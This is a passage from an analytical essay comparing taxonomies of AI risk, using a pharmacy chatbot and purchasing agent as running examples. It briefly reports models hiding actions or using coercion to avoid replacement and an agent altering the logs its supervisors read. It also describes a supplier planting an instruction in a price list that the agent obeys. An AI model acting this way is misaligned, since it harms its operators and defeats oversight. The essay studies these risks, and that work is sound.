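Other cases are less clear than the funeral. Shah and colleagues classify an AI's advice to put glue on pizza to help the cheese stick as a mistake, because the system had failed to recognise sarcasm. If a probe showed that the system had recognised the sarcasm and passed on the advice anyway, it would count as misalignment. They also treat flawed training data as a reason inside the system, so many ordinary errors could count as misalignment.

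The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment and sets aside mistakes and structural risks. Mistakes involve no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. Shah and colleagues expect such engineering to work about as well for AI. They make exceptions for research that produces a dangerous technology before anyone understands it, and for military uses, where competition may lead countries to deploy AI despite the risks. Structural risks are a larger class, but each one tends to need its own solution. Many also require new norms or institutions, which an AI developer can do little to create.

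These reasons make sense for a developer deciding what to work on, but the two omissions interact. The argument about mistakes depends on people continuing to take the usual precautions, and competition might stop them. The rushed release is a mistake with a structural cause, so it falls outside the paper's scope both as a mistake and as a structural problem.

Shah and colleagues say that their areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company. Shah and colleagues expect developers to handle such cases by combining the defences for each area.

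### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

Bengio and colleagues use only three classes. In Dobbe's summary of the definitions in the 2025 edition, malicious use means that someone uses AI to cause harm, and malfunctions are failures that can lead to unintended harm. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

Loss of control is a malfunction in this scheme, alongside invented facts and faulty code. DeepMind's scheme would usually put these in different categories, and it also divides loss of control. A system actively escaping control falls under misalignment, while a gradual handover of decisions to AI falls under structural risk.

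In the 2025 edition, the systemic class included market concentration, environmental damage, privacy, copyright and effects on jobs. The 2026 edition covers only the labour market and people's ability to make their own choices. Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do, so the shorter list does not mean they changed their minds about what is systemic.

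The 2026 edition discusses pressure to release products quickly in its chapter on managing risk, as something that makes the job harder, rather than as a class of risk. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) used a term that would suit this pressure, "cross-cutting risk factor", meaning a condition that contributes to several risks. This seems a better way to handle competition than giving it a separate class. The rushed release can then be classed as a malfunction, with competition as a contributing risk factor, without anyone having to decide which of the two matters more.

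### The three cases compared

| Scheme | Price cut | Planted instruction | Rushed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | By mistake, after deployment | On purpose, after deployment | By mistake, before deployment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Between accident and misuse | Misuse, and also an accident | Accident with structural causes |
| Critch and Russell | Depends on what the developer expected | Depends on who counts as a creator | Worse than expected, or wilful indifference |
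| Shah and colleagues | Mistake or misalignment | Misuse, perhaps with misalignment | Mistake, perhaps structural |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | Malicious use, and also a malfunction | Malfunction |

In DeepMind's scheme, the price cut is not misuse, because the manager did not intend any harm. If the agent's records showed that the wholesaler had no licence, the purchase looks like misalignment; otherwise it was a mistake. The manager's recklessness does not affect the classification. A pharmacy chain that relied on this scheme might improve the agent but never tell its managers to stop giving such orders. Criminal law has an intermediate category for people who knowingly take an unjustified risk, and a list meant for companies that use AI could borrow it.

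The planted instruction fits two classes because the supplier meant to cause harm and the agent took orders from a stranger. Shah and colleagues define misuse by the user's intent, but the supplier is only loosely a user, since the pharmacy chain runs the agent. The chain has good reason to call both the police and the developer, so the overlap causes few problems except when counting incidents.

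Reducing one class of risk can also increase another. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. An agent that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to a user who wants to do terrible things. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and they recommend robustness, AI control and especially good governance to limit misuse. A developer that measured only its progress on misalignment could therefore increase the total risk without noticing.

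### Safety and security

Engineers often make a simpler division by intent, in which safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns an adversary. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, recommend it for AI and illustrate it with a message m that Alice sends to Bob. To guard against noise on the line, Alice adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message:

S = CRC(m)

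Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise has changed the message, the result will almost certainly differ from S. This does not stop Eve, who can replace the message and calculate a new checksum to match. Alice therefore needs a code that also depends on a secret key k, which Eve does not have:

S = MAC(m, k)

The pharmacy chain could use a checksum to detect a price list that had arrived garbled, and a key to detect one that an outsider had altered. Neither would reveal the planted instruction, because the supplier wrote the list and would have a valid key. The agent needs another defence, such as a rule that nothing in a price list counts as an instruction.

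Lin and colleagues acknowledge that safety and security affect each other. A hacker who hijacks a car can make it crash, and an attacker can exploit a model's predictable bias. They define security as resistance to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. The poisoner who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about dangerous doses attacks none of these, and the harm is intended, so the case falls under neither security nor safety as they define them. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they count deliberate misuse as a security threat, which would cover the poisoner.

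Misaligned AI is also difficult to classify. Lin and colleagues put it under safety because no person intends the harm, but Shah and colleagues treat the AI itself as a possible adversary and borrow defences from computer security, such as limiting its access as a company would with an employee it did not trust.

The choice of word has also mattered in politics. On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to work on criminal misuse and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also quoted Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, as saying that the institute's work "won't change". The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle,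 said the government seemed to be shifting from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*.

The new name did not follow the engineers' distinction. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the country must not ignore them, which puts misalignment under security. Kyle told Parliament on the same day that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The government clearly left out bias, which Lin and colleagues count as a safety problem. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", a description that would also have fitted its old name.

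In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) cites the renaming as an open admission of a wider shift. The argument is mainly about frontier safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangers in their strongest models trigger which safeguards. Singhal thinks these frameworks resemble security more than safety in three ways. First, security depends on a policy that the system's owner writes, whereas safety depends on how much risk society will tolerate. Second, safety is a property of a whole system, including its users, while security often protects a boundary around one component. Third, security work has no natural end because adversaries adapt, but safety work can stop when the remaining risk is tolerable, at least until conditions change.

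Singhal illustrates the difference between security and safety with a gun locked in a safe that only its owner can open. The lock makes the gun secure, but a safe society is one where people do not shoot each other, which depends more on laws, training and norms than on locks. Lin and colleagues divide the two differently. They would count a safeguard against a misaligned model as safety because there is no human attacker, while Singhal counts it as security because the developer decides what the model may do.

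Singhal also objects to saying that a model has "gone rogue", because a report that blames only the model leaves out the people who supplied its data, ranked its answers, wrote its principles and set the thresholds for its safeguards. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because developers have installed a conscience in its most visible component. The complaint about blaming only the model is reasonable for many descriptions of AI incidents, but less so for DeepMind's misalignment class, which includes causes in training. One of DeepMind's examples is a trading system that learns to commit fraud because its developers reward profits and punish insider trading only when they catch it.

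The main objection to Singhal is that the frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and assign responsibility within the company. Singhal accepts this but replies that the developer still selects the risks, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report are a partial exception, but METR did not ask the public how much risk it would tolerate.

Singhal's claim is about what to call these measures, not how well they work. The name could still mislead a customer. The pharmacy chain might buy an agent whose developer follows its framework exactly. Even if nobody steals the agent and it never deceives its developer or resists a shutdown, it can still carry out the manager's order and buy the weak tablets.

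## Model, system or society: dividing by where the failure arises

When the weak tablets that the purchasing agent bought make patients ill, an investigator could place the failure in the model that chose the supplier, in the company that let it spend money unchecked, or in a market where an unlicensed wholesaler can trade. Some lists sort problems this way, by where the failure arises. Most people who write these lists think AI safety research pays too much attention to the model and too little to everything around it.

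### *Concrete Problems* and real accidents

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the list by Amodei and colleagues with real incidents. It covers three of the list's five problems, leaving out reward hacking and distributional shift.

For safe exploration, they chose two fatal crashes: one in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky, and the Uber crash in Arizona in 2018. The heading fits, since both companies were using data from public roads to improve unfinished software, but it leaves out much of what the US National Transportation Safety Board found. Uber's operator was looking at a phone, which resembles the absent supervisor in the gridworlds. Managers could review operators' behaviour but rarely did, and the board criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla was interruptible,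 since its driver could take over at any time, but the driver relied on Autopilot too much to be ready, and the car's steering-wheel check for attention was ineffective.

To illustrate negative side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a lawsuit over the Netflix Prize, in which a contest to improve the company's recommendations exposed subscribers' private records. They also discuss the poorly paid people who label disturbing images, and the energy that training uses. All of this harm comes from people's decisions about how to build the system rather than from an AI agent's actions, and a company may know about the harm and accept it. Amodei and colleagues count only unintended harm as an accident, so their list leaves out harm that the designer accepts.

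The example for scalable oversight is a cancer adviser based on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. Then a new drug changed the guidelines for lung cancer, on evidence that included only four lung cancer patients, too few to change Watson's predictions. The project ended before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. Of the three examples, this one fits its category least well, because it looks just as much like distributional shift. Raji and Dobbe sensibly conclude that some tasks suit machine learning badly, and that a developer can choose not to use it.

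Because they looked for cases to fit each problem, the matches do not show how often the vocabulary fits. The gaps are more informative, since a manager's carelessness or a driver's overconfidence is not a fault in a reward function or a training set. Amodei and colleagues could fairly answer that they were listing research problems for computer scientists and had set privacy and policy aside, but that defends the list only as a research agenda, not as a guide to why accidents happen.

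### One wrong dose at three layers

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), proposes three layers of evaluation that together cover more than the model. A sociotechnical approach treats a technology, its users, its organisations and its setting as one system. The capability layer covers what an AI system and its technical parts do in tests. The human interaction layer covers effects on people who use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and the environment. The same risk can appear at all three layers, and researchers can study the layers in any order.

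Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells the parent of a six-year-old to give two painkiller tablets, which is the adult dose. At the capability layer, evaluators measure how often the model makes such errors. Pharmacists could write 1,000 questions about children's medicines and count the wrong answers. Automatic tests can compare answers with a reference such as Wikipedia, but Weidinger and colleagues note that judging accuracy often takes human expertise, and that these tests become outdated as knowledge changes. They also note that false answers don't always mislead people. An answer of forty tablets would be further from the correct dose than two, but a parent would be less likely to believe it.

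The human interaction layer covers whether parents believe the answer, which researchers can study through experiments. They could show parents the wrong dose for an imaginary child and record how many check the leaflet. They could also test whether putting a warning label on a few answers, such as "not checked by a pharmacist", makes parents trust the rest too much. Earlier studies of misinformation found that labelling some content as false can make unlabelled content seem more accurate.

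At the systemic layer, researchers could compare calls to poison centres in regions with and without the chatbot, or check whether parents have stopped ringing pharmacists. This evidence measures harm most directly, but it arrives late, and many other things affect the number of calls. A trial in a few shops would give earlier results, though it could easily be too small to detect a rare poisoning.

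The first two layers combine in a simple estimate:

children given a wrong dose = questions × error rate × share of parents who follow a wrong answer

With 100,000 questions a year, an error rate of 2% and 10% of parents following a wrong answer, the estimate is 200 children. If an update halves the error rate to 1%, but parents become so used to good answers that 30% follow a wrong one, the estimate rises to 300 even though the model has improved. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is plausible. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "calibration debt" for the gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should. The gap can grow with every satisfactory answer, and severe failures may be too rare to correct it.

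When Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the available evaluations in October 2023, most assessed the capability layer, and 75% tested only text. Few evaluated human interaction or systemic impact, so for many risks developers could measure the rate of errors but not how people responded to them.

### Where the harm lands

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) starts instead with the people and institutions harmed. It reviews 172 articles and frameworks, mostly from computing research, and groups the harms found in them into five classes.

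| Class | What it covers | What the pharmacy chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Unjust beliefs about social groups | Assume that a doctor in a question is a man |
| Allocative | Unequal access to resources and opportunities | Offer fewer free consultations to people from poor districts |
| Quality of service | Worse performance for some groups | Misunderstand parents who speak a dialect |
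| Interpersonal | Damage to relationships, health, privacy or control over one's life | Cause a child's illness with a wrong dose |
| Societal | Damage to knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Spread false doses to other websites |

One wrong answer can belong to several classes. In a study that Shelby and colleagues cite, speech recognition systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. If a spoken version of the chatbot had the same weakness, some families would get wrong doses more often. That would be a quality-of-service harm. A child's illness would be an interpersonal harm, and the spread of the false dose would be a societal one. Shelby and colleagues accept these overlaps and encourage developers to consider several kinds of harm at once.

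Their classes help a company decide whom to ask about a product, but do not show what to repair. The child's illness is an interpersonal harm whether the cause was bad training data or a confusing screen. Shelby and colleagues also acknowledge that their sources mostly reflect European and American views and leave out much of what community groups know. A ready-made list could stop developers from imagining harms not on it.

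### Can a model be safe by itself?

Dobbe's 2025 paper describing the "curse of flexibility" took the argument further in response to the *International AI Safety Report*. The report defined the safety of an AI system as "the property of avoiding harmful outputs", and its definition of a system included models, filters and user interfaces, but not users. Dobbe objects that this confuses safety with reliability, which engineers can assess in a single component. Safety depends on how all the components, people and surroundings act together, so testing a model alone cannot establish it. This is the principle behind Leveson's STAMP and STPA.

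Dobbe argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can help someone persecute a minority. Weather models used in aviation are sometimes wrong, but flights can remain safe because new measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes. The weather example is stronger because it shows how a good system can make up for a poor component. The facial recognition example mostly shows that people can use a reliable tool to do harm, which many lists already cover as misuse.

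Dobbe also objects to calling the results of malfunctions "unintended harm" when only the user is surprised. Once developers know that a chatbot invents doses, they can foresee that some parents will believe it, so those who build or deploy the chatbot are responsible for preventing the harm. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because safety requirements come from a particular use. He recommends simpler, more specialised systems for many safety-critical jobs.

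The best reply to Dobbe is that a capable agent may carry a dangerous tendency into any setting. If training has taught a model to deceive people who get in its way, it might do so while buying medicines, writing software or handling bank transfers, and the common factor would be the model. Developers would then have good reason to look for the tendency before anyone chose a use, much as chemists can find out that a substance is toxic without knowing who will handle it. Unlike a weather model, an agent may also be able to change the system that is supposed to make up for its faults. For example, an agent with access to a company's network might alter the logs that its supervisors read.

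Some evidence supports this. In simulations that Kasneci and Kasneci discuss, advanced models sometimes hid what they were doing or used coercion to avoid being replaced. In the AI Security Institute's hacking test, a model also acted against outsiders without permission. But the setting mattered in both cases, because the simulations deliberately put the models under pressure and the test ran without the usual safeguards against hacking.

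Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that a model which behaves well under one kind of oversight may not do so with different tools, incentives or monitoring. This is a problem for both sides. As Dobbe argues, developers cannot certify a model once for every use, but a company analysing its own system also cannot assume it already knows how the model will behave.

Dobbe is right about tools whose outputs have no effect until someone acts on them, if people can judge those outputs. The pharmacy chatbot is such a tool if a pharmacist approves each dose, and the service could then be safe even with a fairly unreliable model. The reply is right about agents that can take many kinds of action without approval and interfere with their own safeguards. The reply matters most when thousands of companies use the same model, because one bad tendency could then appear in all of them. A purchasing agent whose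 orders need a manager's signature falls between the two, and gets closer to the second kind as its deals become harder for the manager to understand.

Even when the hazard is in the model, the best defence may be outside it. Kasneci and Kasneci would let a model propose actions but have a separate system authorise them. Low-risk actions could proceed automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. This closely resembles AI control. The two sides therefore disagree more about where danger comes from than about what to build.

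### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, counted where failures arose in 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's incident monitor and the rest from two smaller databases. After a pilot, two researchers independently coded each incident and settled their disagreements by discussion. They recorded up to one harm to individuals, one harm to society and one primary failure, meaning the failure closest to the harm.

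| Where the primary failure arose | Incidents | Share | Largest group within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisations and users' reliance | 779 | 59% | Violating the norms of a setting, such as what suits a child's age (398) |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% | Malicious use (228) |
| Model behaviour | 196 | 15% | Unreliable performance (128) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 | 4% | Leaks of private information (nearly all) |

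The most common harms to individuals were to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, of which 316 involved sexualised depictions. Psychological harm came next, with 409.

In one case, which Jiao and colleagues coded as malicious use, pupils at a Spanish school used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so a feature that protected only its users would not have helped them. In another case, a 14-year-old boy died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The primary failure was excessive reliance or a misleadingly human-like design. Testing messages one at a time could miss such a danger, because each message might be acceptable on its own.

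The line between model and deployment is less clear than it looks in the table. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as unreliable performance, although they attribute its severity to a procedure in which nobody checked the alarm before police responded. But they put Snapchat's chatbot under deployment because it discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Another coder might have attributed both failures to the model.

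To measure this uncertainty, the two researchers compared how they had each coded 150 incidents before discussing them. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harms and 0.67 for failures, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Researchers conventionally want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions, so Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional. Some of the hardest distinctions, such as that between improper and malicious use, were between groups in the same row of the table, so the row totals may be more reliable than the score of 0.67 implies.

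A bigger problem is that the counts are incomplete. Journalists are more likely to report sudden and shocking events than a dependence that develops slowly in private. Developers also correct many faults before release, so those faults never become incidents. Model testing could therefore have prevented a great deal of harm even though model failures make up only 15% of the count. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a model can pass its tests and still be part of a product that harms children. It is weak evidence about capable agents because its cases mostly involve image generators, chatbots, recommendation feeds and detectors.

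### Lessons from older disasters

Kroll and colleagues looked for similar patterns in disasters that mostly had nothing to do with AI. The title of their paper, *Unsafe at any AUC*, adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which challenged the car industry's habit of blaming drivers for crashes. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for a model's performance. They describe six lessons that organisations have repeatedly failed to learn:

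| Lesson | Earlier case | Possible counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risks | Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, some engineers knew that cold could make its seals fail | Treating a benchmark score as proof of safety |
| Incentives favour growth over safety | Boeing limited safety work on the 737 MAX under business pressure | Rewarding releases while safety reviewers have no veto |
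| Constant rush uses up safety margins | The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after shortening its overhaul | Releasing test versions that other services come to depend on |
| People suppress bad news | Silicon Valley Bank changed its risk model after a test revealed a weakness | Sending research on harms through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe components do not guarantee a safe system | At Chernobyl, investigators found no single failed component that explained the disaster | Relying on a filter to make a whole product safe |
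| Blame falls on operators | Investigators blamed the pilots of Air France flight 447 | Making a human reviewer responsible for a model's mistakes |

The last lesson applies to medical advice. If a chatbot recommends a medicine that a patient should not take, people may blame the nurse who checks its answers, even if the nurse had too little information to notice the error. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure. Adding a human check can therefore shift blame away from a company without making patients less likely to receive wrong doses.

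Kroll and colleagues chose cases whose outcomes they already knew. Many organisations rush their work and never have a disaster, so the cases show how such conditions can contribute to one, but not how often they do. The cases also cannot rule out dangers that start in a model, because none of the older technologies could form a plan to avoid correction.

Kroll and colleagues' practical advice is more convincing. They warn against treating a "safety culture" as another component to install. In experiments, appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was only a role. Some of Challenger's engineers warned against launching in the cold but could not stop the launch. An organisation therefore needs to agree beforehand which warnings will stop a project.

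Reliability engineers at large websites, for example, set an "error budget", a limit on how much a service may fail. If the service exceeds it, the company delays new features, and managers who override the rule must explain why. A pharmacy chain could similarly halt updates to its chatbot when pharmacists find more than a set number of wrong doses in a month. The method depends on failures that are frequent enough to count and mild enough to survive, so it would give little warning of a catastrophe that had never happened before.

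## Near or distant, ordinary or catastrophic: dividing by time and severity

An error budget suits wrong doses better than unprecedented catastrophes, which can make the two seem like separate subjects. Many writers list familiar harms separately from possible catastrophes, calling the first "near-term" and the second "long-term". These labels refer only to time, but people usually use them to mean several other things as well.

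### What "near-term" can mean

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found four questions behind the labels "near-term" and "long-term", each a matter of degree: how capable the systems causing the problem are, from existing ones to much more advanced ones; when the effects reach society; how certain the effects are; and how extreme they could be.

Authors often switch criteria partway through a definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone cite a career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise mostly when AI is much more advanced. Because the first definition depends on dates and the second on capability, a harm that today's AI causes thirty years from now fits neither.

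Such harms exist. Suppose the pharmacy chain uses an existing model, trained on past sales, to decide where to open shops. People in poor districts spent less, so the model recommends fewer shops there. Much of the damage comes decades later, when people who grew up far from a pharmacy reach middle age in worse health. The table compares this with three other cases.

| Case | Capability | When the harm arrives | How certain it is | How extreme it is |
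|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot names a wrong dose | Existing | Now | Well understood | Usually one patient |
| The shop model neglects poor districts | Existing | Over decades | Clear cause, unclear size | Many people, but no catastrophe |
| A terrorist designs a pathogen with AI | Existing or slightly better | Within years | Partly understood | Possibly millions of deaths |
| AI systems take over | Much more advanced | Possibly within a year, according to Christiano | Disputed | Existential |

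The shop model uses near-term technology but has long-term effects, while Christiano's takeover is the reverse. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that researchers who use only two labels will overlook cases like the shop model. Their example is algorithms whose injustices could have lasting, irreversible effects on inequality, and they place their own research in this area.

The labels also lead people to mistake what they disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* did not depend on an early date. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether work on the problem was important and feasible then.

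The largest dangers tend to be the most speculative, so certainty and severity often favor different problems. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People also differ over values. Someone who thinks the worst-off should be helped first may choose to work on discrimination regardless of when superintelligence arrives.

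### One blow or many

Writers on existential risk have usually pictured a single sudden event. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this view the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

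Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has all but ended rational public debate, and criminals use hacked household devices to attack national infrastructure. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust the news, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

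Misinformation, inequality and poor computer security rarely appear on lists of existential risks because none of them could plausibly end humanity's prospects alone. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a harm also qualifies if it could do so in combination with others, although Kasirzadeh does not think every social harm meets even this looser test.

The two hypotheses also suggest different defences. Kasirzadeh recommends guarding against a decisive catastrophe through central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulating risks, Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

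### Does the accumulation argument work?

For the argument to hold, AI has to weaken institutions, weak institutions have to let a shock spread, the shock has to cause a collapse, and the collapse has to be permanent. The first two steps are plausible. Power cuts already spread from one station to a whole grid, and people who distrust every news source may well cooperate less in an emergency.

The third step is harder to judge. Under Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, a modest disturbance can bring down a fragile society, but the trigger in the story is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster for a healthy society too. If a society with trusted institutions and less inequality would recover from the same attack, the accumulation of earlier harms matters a great deal. Otherwise, the attack is itself a decisive catastrophe, and the earlier harms are mostly background.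 Kasirzadeh gives reasons to expect a difference, such as distrust getting in the way of repairs, but does not estimate its size.

The last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity by saying that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That is a good reason to think a collapse would spread further than in the past, but not that it would last forever. The same connections also carried vaccines around the world.

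Harms can also provoke corrections, as when voters demand regulation or people learn to doubt forged videos. Some harms may partly offset others, since surveillance that violates people's rights might help police find whoever attacked the grid. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries but leaves the critical thresholds to later work. Without those thresholds, nobody can tell how close a society is to collapse, or why bad schools and droughts, which also weaken it, should be left off the list.

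A more modest version of the argument holds up better. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats today's AI as something that can make other existential risks worse. In symbols:

P(catastrophe) = P(shock) × P(no recovery, given the shock)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe shock has a 10% chance of happening this century and that a healthy society has a 1% chance of never recovering from it. The risk of catastrophe is then 0.1%. If misinformation and inequality raise the chance of never recovering to 3%, the risk becomes 0.3%, although neither could cause a catastrophe alone. This calculation doesn't depend on a threshold or a scenario set in 2040. By this reasoning, misinformation and inequality belong on a list of existential risks because they make people more vulnerable. That is a weaker claim than Kasirzadeh's, but it is still a reason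 to work on them.

### The distraction argument

On either version, work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Many critics think attention to existential risk is less likely to help with present harms, and that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. *Mind the Gap!*, by Roytburg and Miller, describes the result as "deferred justice", in which marginalised groups have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative danger.

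Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects. They ask of each effect whether it occurs, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Main reply |
|---|---|
| Hype and investment increase | Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
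| Technology executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives were powerful already, and many academics signed the same warnings |
| AI companies steer debate towards future risks | Companies also respond to present harms, as when Google's chief executive called biased output from its Gemini model "unacceptable" |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

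The second premise is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that the amount of attention is not always fixed, and that fear of extinction may strengthen the case for regulating AI now. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased text from training data may help with discrimination but do little about a system that escapes human control.

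Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Their reply about investment is convincing, but the one about politicians is less so. A few bills on deepfakes show that legislators had not forgotten present harms, but not how many more bills they would have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias and fraud, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments.

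Sinha (2026) made the same complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writing that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, after a security incident at the AI company Hugging Face and the public resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher. By Sinha's count, safety concerns have taken over the discussion at least once a year since the 2023 letter.

### Three survey experiments

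One part of the argument, that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, is easy to test. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

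The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The P values indicate how easily chance could produce a difference that large, and researchers usually want a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the values because they were testing many hypotheses.

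| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 in the first study (P below 0.01) | Up 0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Up 0.36 in the second study (P = 0.37) | Up 0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Down 0.42 in the second study (P = 0.051) | Up 0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The fall of 0.42 is what the distraction argument predicts, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not reappear in the larger third study, though participants there rated every statement instead of one per category. The other results suggest slightly more concern about immediate harms, or no change. People in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a simple version of the argument, in which a reader who starts to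 worry about extinction stops worrying about bias.

The experiments give little evidence about how money and research effort are allocated. A participant can give every danger a high rating, but a foundation with ten grants to award cannot fund twenty projects. Its director might care about discrimination as much as ever and still move three grants from discrimination to loss of control. A minister's time, a newspaper's front page and a student's choice of thesis are limited in the same way. A few people make these decisions, and average public opinion may hardly affect them. Five headlines are also very little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas, spend money and choose which experts to consult. Grant records and parliamentary timetables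 would be better evidence if researchers could work out what would have happened without the warnings.

### When the long term is next year

It is harder for critics to call superintelligence a distant problem now than it was in 2016. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave new forecasts in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All of them expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

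Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. They take this to mean that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusions.

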